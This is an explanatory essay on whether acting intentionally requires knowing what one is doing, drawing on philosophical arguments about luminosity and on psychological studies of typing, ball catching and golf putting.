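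The second study, also with 250 people, used habits instead of skilled shots. Suzy locks her front door every morning. One day she is thinking about work and locks it without being aware of doing so, then walks back from her car to check.

| Average rating (midpoint 4) | Acted intentionally | Knew | Was aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled shots | 5.06 | 2.38 | 2.20 |
| Habits | 4.88 | 3.32 | 3.05 |

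The pattern was similar across most of the stories, but in a miniature-golf story the rating for intentional action was not reliably above the midpoint, and in a story about an oven the rating for knowledge was not reliably below it. Some participants in the second study seemed not to accept that the person in the story was unaware. When the researchers kept only the 133 participants who denied both knowledge and awareness, the average rating for intentional action fell to 4.38, still reliably above the midpoint.

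People were told that the person in each story was unaware, so their low ratings for knowledge are unsurprising. The interesting result is that they still called the action intentional. Anscombe could reply that Andy knew he was shooting and was unaware only of the outcome. Suzy's case is harder for Anscombe, because Suzy is unaware of the whole act. But people may have agreed that Suzy locked the door "intentionally" simply because she did not lock it by accident. Vekony and colleagues claim only that defenders of the thesis need to explain these judgements, not that the judgements refute it.

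### Sisyphus mops the floor

In *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, Piñeros Glasscock adapts Williamson's argument about the cold morning to attack the thesis without relying on anyone's verdict about unusual cases. Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with river water that is clean at noon but gets steadily dirtier, until by midnight it is much filthier than the floors. Sisyphus is good at mopping and concentrates throughout. At noon he is intentionally cleaning the floors, but by midnight he is only making them dirtier.

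Suppose that whenever Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors, he knows that he is. By the margin-for-error principle, if he knows this at one moment, he is still intentionally cleaning them a millisecond later. Repeating this step implies that he is still intentionally cleaning them at midnight, but at midnight he is not. Piñeros Glasscock concludes that at some point Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors without knowing it.

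At midnight Sisyphus is not even cleaning unsuccessfully, because mopping with mud is not cleaning, just as nobody can be crossing a road in a desert many kilometres from the nearest road. This is also why Piñeros Glasscock thinks the argument works better for actions than for feelings. Weatherson's reply about feelings and beliefs that stop together does not apply here, because the state of the water does not depend on what Sisyphus believes.

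A defender might answer that Sisyphus's intention settles what he is doing, so that he stops intending to clean, and stops believing that he is cleaning, at the right moment. Piñeros Glasscock responds with Anscombe's own example of a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving reports. If his workers obey, he knows what they are building. But if only the electrician obeys, and all the others ignore him or bungle the work, his belief about the wiring is true only by luck, so he does not know it. Intentions, like orders, give knowledge only if they are reliably carried out.

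The same reasoning could apply to trying. Experimenters ask an exhausted woman to keep moving her finger for as long as she can. As she slowly falls asleep, her trying fades into an idle wish. Just before it does, she may be trying to move her finger without knowing it.

*Comment on Action and Luminosity* (American Philosophical Association blog, 2018), a response to an early version of the argument, proposes the weaker thesis that someone acting intentionally is *in a position* to know what she is doing. This is harder to refute because Williamson's kind of argument assumes that finding out whether something is so doesn't change it, but attending to an action can change it. To avoid this difficulty, Piñeros Glasscock has Sisyphus pay full attention throughout. That works for Sisyphus, but people usually exercise automatic skills without such attention.

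### Knowing what one is doing, but not that it is intentional

Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, agree that the argument refutes Piñeros Glasscock's version of the thesis, which requires people to know that they are acting *intentionally*. They propose that someone who does something intentionally need only know, through her know-how, that she is doing it. On their version, if Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors at noon, he knows that he is cleaning them, so he is still cleaning them a millisecond later. But it does not follow that he is still cleaning them intentionally, so the requirement does not apply again and the argument stops after one step.

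Beddor and Pavese's view has an odd consequence, which they accept. Suppose the water becomes too dirty at exactly nine o'clock. Just before nine, Sisyphus is still cleaning the floors, but by too narrow a margin to know it. On their view, he is no longer cleaning them intentionally, although he is mopping with the same skill and aim as before.

They must also deny that any kind of action is intentional by nature, as Anscombe thought greeting was. Otherwise the argument applies again. Suppose that Diogenes greets the souls arriving in the Underworld, one a minute, with less and less enthusiasm. If every greeting is intentional, he knows each time that he is greeting someone, so he also greets the next soul, and so on until midnight, when he actually greets nobody. Beddor and Pavese reply that people can greet someone by accident. As a prank, a driver tells a tourist that the polite local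 greeting is to wave with the left hand. The tourist confuses his hands and waves to an acquaintance with the right, which happens to be correct. He has greeted the acquaintance, but not intentionally.

They keep a knowledge condition mainly because intentional action requires control, and they think control requires knowledge. In their example, the goddess Artemis shoots at what looks like a deer but is a papier-mâché statue. The arrow goes through the statue and hits a real deer behind it. She has good reason to believe that she is shooting a deer, and she is, but her success is outside her control. They say this is because she does not know that she is shooting a deer.

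Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, reply that control does not require knowledge. They suspect that explaining control through know-how is circular, because it is hard to say what exercising know-how is without mentioning control. They then describe a trainee pilot who could easily have woken up in a simulator but is flying a real plane and hitting real targets. Her shots seem well controlled, even if her luck means she does not know that the targets are real. This example is open to dispute, since many people surveyed about similar cases say that the person does have knowledge.

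Their sporting examples are stronger. When Justin Rose was leading the professional golf tour in putts from 10 to 15 feet, he made 43 per cent of them. He has as much control over such putts as anyone, but he misses more than he makes, so he does not know, as he hits one, that he is sinking it. Requiring him to know only that he is using the right means, such as hitting the ball at a certain speed, does not remove the problem, because an attempt at the means can also fail. A footballer may need a particular spin on the ball and get it right only 65 per cent of the time. Control also comes in degrees. Someone who raises her chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent by concentrating harder has gained control, but she still succeeds too rarely to know that she is succeeding.

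### How much of the thesis survives

If these examples are right, a person can do something intentionally without knowing that she is doing that very thing. Recent work has instead looked to know-how for the link between action and knowledge. Mondaca (2026), in *Acción intencional y saber-cómo*, approaches know-how through Anscombe's theory. Timothy Kearl proposes that an intentional action manifests knowledge of action that is part of the agent's ability. If so, Pujols could act from knowledge even on a swing whose outcome he could not know.

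Davidson had already suggested a weaker thesis, that a person who acts knows what she is doing under at least *one* description. Pujols knew that he was swinging a bat, even though he did not know that he was getting a hit. Shepherd and Carter leave open whether this weaker thesis is true. Piñeros Glasscock thinks his argument also refutes it, but his counterexamples are borderline cases, like the woman who has almost fallen asleep.

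Habits are a more serious difficulty for Davidson's version. Sarah Paul describes a driver on "autopilot" who signals left without realising it, and who could find out only by looking at the dashboard. He knows that he is driving home, but that describes the whole journey rather than the signalling. If knowing what one is doing overall is enough, the weaker thesis survives. A defender could also say that the driver knows unconsciously that he is signalling. She would then need evidence other than his report, such as his cancelling the signal when he changes his mind about turning.

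John Schwenkler, who has written a guide to Anscombe's *Intention*, treats knowing what one is doing as the standard case and thinks any exception needs a special explanation. Shepherd and Carter reply that missing putts and spilling eggs are ordinary events that need no special explanation. They are right about descriptions that include the outcome. But exceptions are much rarer for descriptions of what the person is trying to do, and Schwenkler's view is still plausible for those. Someone tying her shoes on purpose normally knows that she is tying them, even if she has no idea whether the bow will hold. She can know this without knowing which loop goes over which.

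## What do skilled people not know about how they do it?

A child learning to tie a bow may say "left over right" to herself at every crossing. Thirty years later she ties it while talking about something else and cannot say which loop goes where. Psychologists have three well-known accounts of what practice changes. The accounts differ on whether she still has the rule in some form, and so on what she should be able to report.

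### From following instructions to remembering answers

In a 1967 textbook, Paul Fitts and Michael Posner described three stages of learning a skill. In the cognitive stage, the learner works out what to do, often from instructions, and makes many mistakes. In the associative stage, she learns to connect each situation with the right action. In the autonomous stage, she acts fast, with little attention, and no longer talks herself through it. This account describes the change more than it explains it, but it implies that a beginner can say more about her method than an expert can.

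In the early 1980s, John Anderson proposed that learners start with facts and, through practice, develop procedures they cannot inspect. A learner driver, for example, can state that turning the wheel left in reverse sends the back of the car left. At first she has to recall this fact and work out what it implies each time. With practice she acquires a procedure that takes her straight from the situation to the action, and procedures that always follow one another merge into one. She may still remember the original fact, as a driving instructor does, or forget it because she no longer uses it.

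Gordon Logan suggested in 1988 that practice mainly adds memories. Someone who counts to work out which letter comes two after A also stores a memory of the answer, which Logan calls an instance. Next time, counting and remembering run in parallel, and she uses whichever finishes first. The more instances she has stored, the more likely one of them is to come back quickly. If counting always takes 2 seconds and each memory independently takes a random time between 1 and 3 seconds, she needs an average of 1.75 seconds with one memory, 1.47 with three, 1.20 with nine and 1.10 with nineteen. Practice speeds up real skills in much the same way, a lot at first and then less and less.

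On Logan's account, the practised person has stopped using the rule. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, quoted in *Skill* (Stanley and Williamson, 2017), held a similar view for different reasons. He compared rules to the training wheels on a child's bicycle. Once the child can ride without them, nobody supposes that the wheels are still there but invisible.

| Account | What practice does | What a skilled person should be able to report |
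|---|---|---|
| Fitts and Posner | Makes attention to the steps unnecessary | Less than she could as a beginner |
| Anderson | Turns stated facts into procedures | The original facts, unless she has forgotten them, but not the procedures |
| Logan | Adds memories of earlier solutions | The answer, and perhaps that she remembered it, but no steps |

An expert who cannot explain how she does something fits all three accounts. A skill that never involved a stated rule would be harder for Fitts and Posner, and for Anderson, to explain. *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010) describes some evidence of this from golf, where Rich Masters and his colleagues found that people who learned to putt while doing a second task could report few rules afterwards.

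### The two loops of typing

Typing is a convenient skill to study because a computer can time every keystroke and the keys have known positions. In Logan and Matthew Crump's account, two loops control typing. *Pushing Typists Back on the Learning Curve* (Yamaguchi and Logan, 2014) describes them in detail. The outer loop turns a text or a thought into words and passes them to the inner loop one at a time. The inner loop activates all of a word's keystrokes at once and carries them out in the right order.

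The loops also use different feedback. The outer loop checks the words on the screen, while the inner loop uses the feel of the keys and the moving fingers. Neither needs information about how the other works. If people can report only what the outer loop handles, a typist will know which word she is typing but not which finger she is using.

A beginner reads a letter, looks for the key, presses it and goes on to the next letter, with no division between loops. Yamaguchi and Logan tried to make skilled typists type like beginners again in two ways. They scrambled the letters of words so that typists could not treat a word as a single unit, and they replaced the keyboard with a laser image projected on to a flat surface so that typists could not feel the keys. Scrambling broke up the units, but typists using the laser keyboard still planned and remembered familiar words as wholes, even though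 it slowed their typing a great deal. So the division between the loops seems to depend on knowing the words and not on how smoothly someone types.

The theory would explain why typists can't describe their keystrokes, but the explanation would be circular if their poor descriptions were the only evidence that the outer loop lacks this information. The theory also needs evidence from how people type.

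### Fifteen letters on a blank keyboard

In *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013; in print 2014) tested what typists can say about where the keys are. In the main comparison, described in Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'*, a hundred people took a typing test, averaging 72 words a minute and hitting the right key 94 per cent of the time. They then had 80 seconds to write the letters on a picture of a blank keyboard, and on average placed 15 of the 26 correctly (about 57 per cent). When Snyder and colleagues cued people key by key, accuracy rose to 79 per cent, still well below the 94 per cent for typing.

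The typists placed fifteen letters correctly, whereas random placement on the 26 keys would get one right on average. They therefore had a good deal of knowledge that they could state, and the cues brought out more. A person who leaves R off the blank keyboard may well be able to answer when asked about that key alone.

The comparison also favours typing in two ways. First, a typing test uses E far more often than Q, while the blank keyboard gives every letter equal weight, so a typist who knows only the common letters will do much better when typing. Second, typists can usually see the keyboard. When researchers put a cardboard box over typists' hands and keyboard, errors on ordinary English words rose from about 5 per cent to about 41 per cent. Some of these typists may have lost their starting position and then missed every key by one, but errors were still far more common under the box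 in a second experiment, where people could check their hand position before each word.

Logan and his colleagues found that typists who use their own style are almost as fast and accurate as trained touch typists as long as they can see the keyboard, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Ready, Set, Type! Touch Typists Are Faster, But Not By Much*. Many people therefore seem to depend on glancing at the keys. Hitting a key correctly doesn't show that a typist knows its position, because she may have just looked.

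### A map or a set of routes

The box experiments also tested what form the typists' knowledge takes. People typed English words, invented strings that used common English letter pairs, and random strings. They made errors on about 41 per cent of keystrokes for both the words and the English-like strings, and on 47 per cent for random strings. If they stored the movements for each word separately, they should have typed the real words most accurately. The higher error rate for random strings is partly explained by their rare letters, which typists missed more often than common ones. But typists also missed several individual letters more often in random strings than in the other strings.

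These results suggest that a typist has many separate memories of reaching particular keys and of moving from one key to the next, as Logan's instance theory predicts. An online study of 400 typists by Behmer and Crump, described in *Typing expertise in a large student population* (Pinet, Zielinski and colleagues, 2022), also suggests this. How people's speed depended on common letter sequences changed with skill, as a general theory of memory would predict. But the difference of six percentage points is small and does not rule out that typists also have a rough map.

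Someone can know the way from the station to her office, and from her office to the café, without being able to draw a map of the streets. Filling in a blank keyboard is like drawing that map. If a typist knows only how to get from one key to another, she may fail the test because she has no map, not because she has one she cannot access. This is the most serious objection to treating the experiment as evidence of knowledge that people do not know they have.

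A fairer test would let typists find the keys as they normally do. Liu, Crump and Logan (2010), in *Do you know where your fingers have been?*, asked people to judge in which direction one letter lies from another on the keyboard. One group had to imagine the keyboard, another could look at it, and a third typed the two letters before answering. The group that imagined the keyboard was slower and less accurate than the other two. In a second experiment, people had to place one key relative to another, and those who imagined the keyboard again did worst on both direction and distance.

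Typing the letters therefore helped. Moving her fingers may have reminded the typist of something she already knew, or she may have learned the answer only by noticing where her fingers went.

### Did typists once know the layout and forget it?

Many older typists had to memorise the keyboard in their first lessons, as Logan remembers doing. They might once have known the layout perfectly and then forgotten it through disuse, which Fitts and Posner's stages and Anderson's theory both allow. Snyder and colleagues tested this by teaching 24 skilled typists the Dvorak keyboard, which has most of the letters in different places. Once the typists were reasonably proficient, they placed 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard, about as many as people placed on the familiar one.

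The experiment shows that people who have just learned a keyboard layout know it about as incompletely as people who have used one for years. If years of automatic typing had made people forget a layout they once knew fully, the recent learners should have done much better. The result doesn't establish Logan's stronger conclusion, that typists cannot know what they are doing because "we don't consciously learn how to do it in the first place". The learners got 17 of the 26 letters right, about 65 per cent, so they could state plenty of what they had learned. Unlike ordinary beginners, they also already knew how to type, and they took the test only after they had gained some proficiency. Testing learners every few minutes from the first lesson would show whether they knew more of the layout for a time and then lost it.

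Most people now learn to type without lessons. Pinet and colleagues tested 1,301 students at a French university, only 17 of whom reported any formal training, and found that frequent keyboard use alone can make people highly proficient. Because the letters are on the keys, a beginner doesn't need to memorise where they are. She can follow a rule she could easily state, "find the letter and press it", and gradually stop needing to look. If people learn this way, they start from a stated rule, as Fitts and Posner supposed, but the rule is about searching, and they need not know any facts about the layout even at this conscious stage.

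### Slowing down after errors that the screen does not show

Logan and Crump reported a more revealing experiment in 2010, which does not depend on anyone's ability to draw a keyboard. Typists copied words while a computer secretly changed some of what appeared on the screen, sometimes correcting a typist's error and sometimes inserting an error into a correctly typed word. When asked, typists mostly went by the screen, taking credit for the corrected words and blame for the inserted errors.

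The typists' speed reflected what they had really typed. In Science News' *The fingers don’t lie*, Logan remarks that "the fingers knew the truth". People normally slow down just after hitting a wrong key. The typists did so after their own errors even when the screen showed the right word, but not after errors that the computer had added.

This is good evidence for two loops, because one process follows the screen and another follows the keystrokes. The usual objections about forgetting and caution are also weak here. The typists had only just typed the word they reported on, and a cautious person might withhold a judgement but would not confess to an error she hadn't made. It is harder to exclude the possibility that a typist felt a slip, saw a perfect word and trusted the screen, which would be sensible because computers don't usually correct or introduce typing errors in secret. In that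 case she was briefly aware of something wrong and dismissed it.

Logan's remark about the fingers is a figure of speech. A typist slows down after an error because part of the system that controls her hands registers a mismatch between the intended movement and the actual one. A thermostat also registers mismatches, so this doesn't show that the typist knew about her error. To show that, we would need to find her using the information for something else, such as betting on whether the word was right.

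Rieger and Bart (2016), in *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, suggest how people can depend on information they hardly notice. They asked 132 ten-finger typists and 161 people with other typing styles how much attention they paid to the template, the screen, the keyboard, their fingers and the feel of typing. Both groups put the feel of typing at or near the bottom. Yet earlier experiments they review showed that ten-finger typists type more slowly and make more errors when they lose the feel of the keys. In the survey, ten-finger typists said they relied on touch to detect errors more than the others did, which suggests that they notice it mainly when something goes wrong.

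### Why the gaze keeps rising as the ball comes down

Typists leave gaps and misplace some letters when they describe the keyboard, but they don't usually have a false theory of it. People who catch balls, however, can be sure of an explanation of how they do it that would make them miss if they followed it.

Reed and colleagues studied balls that come straight towards the catcher, who has to decide only whether to run forwards or backwards. To do this, people use the angle between their line of sight to the ball and the horizontal. Suppose a ball leaves a thrower at eye level, travels towards the catcher at a steady speed *v* and reaches her eye after *T* seconds. Ignoring air resistance, its height above eye level after *t* seconds is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its distance from her is *v*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of the angle of gaze is the height divided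 by the distance, and the factor *T* − *t* cancels:

tan α = *gt* / 2*v*.

So the tangent grows at a constant rate for the whole flight, and the angle keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If the thrower is 20 m away and the ball takes two seconds, the angle is about 14° after half a second, 26° after one second, 36° after a second and a half and 44° as the ball arrives. The ball starts to fall after one second, but the catcher keeps looking higher because the ball is getting closer faster than it is dropping.

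Fielders run at a speed that keeps their angle of gaze rising at a decreasing rate. A fielder's gaze rises and then falls if the ball is going to land in front of her, and rises faster and faster if it is going over her head. When running forwards, she therefore speeds up if her gaze starts to drop and slows down if it starts to rise too fast. These corrections bring her to the ball as it lands, without her having to work out where that will be. According to Reed and colleagues, this strategy works whatever the speed of the throw and with air resistance.

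In their first experiment, they asked 18 people who thought themselves better than average at ball games to imagine a ball coming from 20 m away and say how they would know whether to stay, run forwards or run back. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze. He tried to work out the answer on the spot and got the details wrong. Some of the others said that they knew from experience, which is true but leaves out what they had learned. The rest said that they watched for the highest point of the flight, staying put if it was halfway between them and the thrower and running forwards if it was nearer to the thrower.

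This would not work. Fielders set off in the right direction before the ball reaches its highest point. They also can't see when it gets there, because their gaze keeps rising smoothly as the ball passes through that point. Air resistance makes the flight lopsided, so the highest point is not halfway. People seem to have pictured a throw from the side, as in a textbook diagram, and described that. They may have been making up a plausible answer to a question they had never considered.

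Reed and colleagues anticipated a reply from David Shanks and Mark St. John, who had argued that some rules may exist in the brain only as the strengths of connections between nerve cells. Nobody can report connection strengths, so failing to report such a rule would not show that anyone had implicit knowledge of it. The rule that links a fielder's gaze to her running speed could be one of these rules. But people can normally tell whether they are looking up or down, so Reed and colleagues asked two more groups only about the direction of their gaze.

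One group heard what the angle of gaze was and had to imagine how it would change during a catch. Most described the change wrongly. The other group caught a ball and then immediately chose from several descriptions of how their gaze had moved. Many did not pick the right one, and some confidently chose a description that matched a ball they could not have caught.

Forgetting is unlikely to explain the wrong answers, because people were asked straight after the catch, and caution doesn't explain answers given with confidence. People also didn't have to find their own words, since they chose from descriptions they were given. The format could still have misled some of them. Someone asked about her gaze might describe the ball instead, and say "My gaze went up and then down" because the ball did. People who find angles confusing could answer better by pointing a finger along their line of sight,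 during the flight or just after it. Even so, it is surprising that people can be wrong about something as simple as whether they were looking higher or lower, seconds after using their gaze to catch a ball.

### Are typists and catchers using knowledge of facts?

Reed and colleagues speak of "unconscious knowledge", but philosophers have long disputed whether a skill is knowledge of facts at all. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that it is not. He reasoned that if acting intelligently always required first considering some fact about how to act, no one could ever begin. People can consider facts well or badly, as when a chess player thinks of a sound maxim at the wrong moment. To consider facts intelligently, she would first have to consider a further fact about which facts to consider, and so on, and she would never move a piece. Ryle also pointed out that people learn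 skills gradually but can learn a fact in an instant.

Ryle thought that facts were of some use to skilled people. Fridland and Pavese's *Introduction to the Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Skill and Expertise* summarises a chapter by Michael Kremer, who stresses that for Ryle people improve by reflecting on their successes and failures, which requires them to be aware of what they are doing and of the results.

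Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (who also argues against the KK principle) have argued since 2001 that know-how is knowledge of facts. They reject the assumption that people must consider a fact before acting on it. Someone leaving a room turns the knob because she knows that this opens the door, but she does not first say so to herself. Ryle's regress does not start if she can act on a fact without considering it.

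*Skill* defines being skilled at something as being disposed to acquire the knowledge that guides doing it. A good tennis player comes to know, on each serve, where to put her racket. She knows a fact about this ball and that spot, even though she could not write it down in general terms for somebody else to use. On this account, a player improves gradually as she comes to know such facts sooner, or comes to know more or better ones. The definition also explains why strength is not skill. Two people who lift with the same technique may be equally skilled, although one can lift 100 pounds and the other 150, because they know the same things about lifting.

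Stanley and Williamson say that an outfielder knows where the ball will land, but this example fits badly with the research on catching. Reed and colleagues defend an account on which he need not know this until he gets there. Stanley and Williamson could choose a different fact, such as that he should run faster now. That seems a better candidate anyway, since it is what he needs to know to catch the ball.

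The KK principle is about knowledge of facts, so whether it applies to skill depends on who is right. If Ryle is right, a typist's ability to hit R is not knowledge of a fact, and the principle does not apply to it. The only related question is then whether she knows that she knows how to type. Kirley's out-of-practice pianist did not know that she could still play her sonata, but most typists have no doubt that they can type.

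If Stanley and Williamson are right, the typist knows a fact when she hits R, something like "R is *there*", as her finger moves towards the key. The blank keyboard test checks whether she knows a different fact, that R is the fourth letter from the left in the top row. She can know the first fact, and know that she knows it, without knowing the second. If someone stopped her mid-word and asked whether she knew where R was, she would probably say yes and press it.

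So typing gives a counterexample to the KK principle only if a typist knows where a key is and does not recognise that she knows. An experiment could look for one by asking people to rate their confidence in each letter they place on the blank keyboard. Someone who put R in the right place while convinced that she was guessing would resemble Radford's examinee, Jean, who got his dates right but was sure that he knew no history. Most of the attention has gone to the number of misplaced letters, which does not show whether typists recognise what they know.

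On mixed views, some know-how is knowledge of facts and some is not. Fridland and Pavese report that Will Small thinks such a view fits most naturally with Anscombe's philosophy. A mixed view would suit the two loops well, because a typist knows facts about words and spelling but may have only a basic ability to reach the keys. The KK principle would then be least likely to apply to the parts of a skill that people find hardest to describe.

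It is doubtful that people know how their gaze moves during a catch, because they are confidently wrong about it. Catching may therefore not be the stronger case against the principle that it appears to be. A woman who sincerely believes that her gaze fell at the end of the catch does not seem to know that it rose. A defender of KK can say that her visual system registers the angle, much as her liver registers glucose. Reed and colleagues note that people can use this information for little besides intercepting or avoiding things, which also counts against calling it knowledge of a fact. On Stanley and Williamson's view, she does know that she should run forwards now, and she is well aware of that.

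## Do experts perform without attending to what they are doing?

Typists and fielders may be unable to describe their movements because they never attend to them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this lack of attention was what made someone an expert. In his view, a beginner follows rules, while an expert sees what a situation calls for and does it without thinking. *The perils of automaticity* (Toner, Montero and Moran, 2015) quotes a 1986 book in which Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote that an expert need be "no more aware of" his skill than of his own body.

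Dreyfus also thought that reflection ruins an expert's performance. Cappuccio (2023), in *Dreyfus is right*, retells an exchange about downhill skiers at a 2006 conference in Oslo. When told that professional skiers often check their posture, predict the state of the snow and change tactics on the way down, Dreyfus replied that a skier who starts doing this stops performing as an expert.

People who say that experts act without thinking may mean any of three things:

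1. Experts do not attend to what they are doing.
2. Experts attend to what they are doing but do not remember it afterwards.
3. Experts attend to their goals, such as where the ball should go, and not to their movements.

If experts merely forget what they were doing, they may have known exactly what it was at the time. If they attend to their goals, they are like a typist who knows that she is writing to her sister but not which finger she has just moved. Neither possibility would be enough to support Dreyfus's view, because the skiers were thinking about snow and tactics as well as posture.

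### What golfers remember of a putt

Starting in 2001, the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr, with various colleagues, asked golfers to describe a typical putt and then the putt they had just made. According to Bermúdez's *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, experienced golfers wrote more than novices about a typical putt but less about their last one. In the 2001 experiments, novices listed about two more steps in the mechanics of the stroke, such as how they held the putter. Beilock and Carr called this "expertise-induced amnesia", but they explained it by saying that experts don't need to attend to the steps, not that they forget them.

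The experienced golfers could obviously talk about putting, but Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, doubt that the golfers' answers show what they had been thinking. The instructions told the golfers to pretend that a friend had just walked in, and to describe the putt so that the friend could make the same one, which asks them to teach the putt more than to recall their thoughts. The golfers also wrote their answers after a delay and after at least 70 putts, which in one experiment were all from the same spot. A good golfer who has repeated the same short putt that many times has little left to decide and therefore few thoughts to remember.

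People are less likely to forget what they noticed if they are asked during the action. In a baseball simulation that Rob Gray reported in 2004, expert batters heard a tone and judged whether their bat was moving up or down. Gray predicted that they would make more mistakes about the bat when hitting well than when in a slump. Human Kinetics' *Pressure for flawless performance creates distractions* presents the study as evidence that batters are less aware of their movements when they are playing well. If so, at least part of what experts cannot report was never available to them.

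### Attending to the club or the foot

In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), Beilock, Carr and colleagues tested whether attending to their movements harms experts' performance or is merely unnecessary. They asked 21 experienced student golfers to putt towards a square of tape 1.2 to 1.5 metres away. In one set of 20 putts, the golfers had to say "stop" at the exact moment the club finished its swing. In another, they listened to a series of tones and said "tone" whenever they heard a particular one.

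The ball stopped an average of 19.4 cm from the target when they monitored the club and 13.7 cm when they listened for tones. During practice, with neither task, the average was 15.1 cm, which was reliably better than with the club task but not reliably different from the result with tones.

The club task was strange, though, because the golfers had to monitor when the putter stopped moving, which happens only after the ball has gone and so could not help them. They also had to time a spoken word to the end of every stroke. The second experiment was fairer. Ten novice and ten experienced footballers, all right-footed, dribbled a ball round six cones using only one foot. In one condition, they heard a tone at random moments and said whether the inside or the outside of the foot had last touched the ball. In the other, they listened to a list of words and repeated "thorn" whenever they heard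 it.

| Average time in seconds | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novices, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |
| Experienced, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |

When experienced players used their right foot, attending to it made them almost two seconds slower than listening for a word did, but when they used their left foot, it made them more than a second faster. So attending to movement seems to harm skilled people only in movements they have practised until they no longer need to control each step. The groups were small and each person made only two runs in each condition, so the exact times are uncertain. Practice also always came first, which may partly explain why novices improved in both of the other conditions.

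Rich Masters and his colleagues proposed an explanation in which practice joins the parts of a movement into a single unit, and an expert who attends to the parts breaks the unit up again. She then has to run each part separately, as a beginner does, which is slower and allows errors at every join. If a stroke had ten parts and a 2 per cent chance of an error at each of the nine joins, about one stroke in six would go wrong. A player has not formed such units for movements with the weaker foot, so attention can help with those.

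In Gabriele Wulf's experiments, people did better when they attended to the effects of their movements than when they attended to the movements themselves. She found this even for beginners learning on a ski simulator, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that novice footballers went faster when they attended to their feet.

It may also matter who chooses what to attend to. In *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics*, Toner and Moran found that expert golfers who deliberately adjusted their technique holed as many putts as usual, although the timing of their strokes changed. Arsal and colleagues point out that these golfers could choose what to work on, whereas in the 2002 experiments the researchers chose for them.

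None of this shows what experts attend to when they have no extra task. The best evidence is how little the tones and words disturbed them. In earlier work that Beilock and colleagues describe, experienced golfers who heard words while putting later recognised them as well as words they had heard while doing nothing else, so an easy indoor putt evidently leaves a good golfer plenty of spare attention.

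### Putting again after describing a putt

In 2008 Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson reported that describing a putt could make later ones worse. Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues (2012) describe the experiment in *Novice motor performance*. Eighty golfers putted from 183 cm until they had holed three in a row. For the next five minutes, some described what they remembered of their putting and the others did an unrelated verbal task. Then they all putted until they had again holed three in a row. Among the 40 more skilled golfers, those who had described their putting needed twice as many putts as those who had not. Describing made no reliable difference for the 40 less skilled golfers.

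Flegal and Anderson suggest that recalling facts about a movement temporarily interferes with the memory that controls it. Alternatively, people who have just described their stroke may still be attending to it when they putt again, which would make the experiment a delayed version of the one with the club.

The more skilled golfers were hardly experts, since they averaged 42.5 strokes over nine holes, where par is usually about 36. Describing what they did can also harm beginners. Chauvel and colleagues taught putting to 80 people who had never played golf. Half practised very close to the hole and made few errors, which should leave learners with little they can put into words. The other half practised from further away, made many errors and reported testing more ideas about how to putt. Afterwards, half of each group wrote about their practice while the rest did word puzzles.

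Writing about their practice reliably affected only the people who had made many errors. In a final test of 40 putts, people in this group who had written about their practice holed 28.8 on average, compared with 30.5 for those who had not. The gap is small, but it goes against the idea that only expert skill suffers from being put into words. If describing mainly harmed skill that people cannot put into words, it should have hurt the people who had made few errors most.

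### Why do experts choke?

Beilock (2003), in *When Performance Fails*, defines choking as performing worse than one's skill would suggest, which tends to happen under pressure. A golfer who misses a short putt that would have won a tournament may have choked because the pressure made her attend to her stroke. Gray (2011) suggests that this shift of attention may be one of the main causes of choking. *Choking Under Pressure*, a post on the Brains blog, describes the rival "distraction theory", according to which she chokes because worries about failing draw her attention away from the putt.

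Beilock and Carr's 2001 study included a training experiment that favours the view that people choke because they pay too much attention to what they are doing. As Scientific American describes it, 54 novices learned to putt in three groups. One practised normally, one had a distracting second task, and one practised in front of a video camera, believing that a professional would criticise their performance. Practising with a distraction did not stop people from choking later, but practising in front of the camera did. Perhaps the camera group had got used to attending to themselves, but they may equally have got used to being judged, and so had fewer worries to distract them.

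Each theory may be right about a different kind of task. Bermúdez reports that DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) found that being watched harmed performance on tasks that people do by intuition, while high stakes harmed performance on tasks that require holding information in mind. A footballer in a World Cup match faces both kinds of pressure at once.

In several studies, right-handed athletes performed better under pressure if they first squeezed a soft ball in the left hand, possibly because this suppresses conscious interference with movement. Eng, Little and colleagues (2025), in *Non-dominant hand contractions do not facilitate performance under pressure*, tested this on ordinary computer skills in three experiments. In the first, 87 people either squeezed a rolled-up pair of socks or sat quietly, then had 750 milliseconds to click on each target. In the third, people typed passages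 of text. Pressure made people more anxious in every experiment, but squeezing did not help. This counts more against squeezing as a remedy than against the theory behind it, because squeezing may not suppress conscious thought. Besides, people who have to click faster are likely to be less accurate, whatever they attend to.

### Are students on an indoor green experts?

In *Does bodily awareness interfere with highly skilled movement?*, Barbara Montero challenges the assumption that attending to one's movements harms performance at the highest level of skill. She defines experts as people who have practised thoughtfully and critically almost every day for about ten years, and still do. Bermúdez notes that none of Beilock's golfers meet this definition. They were students who had played for a school team for at least two years or had a handicap below 8. The complaint is reasonable, but Montero's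 definition makes thoughtful practice part of expertise, and someone could practise that way for ten years and still think about very little during a match.

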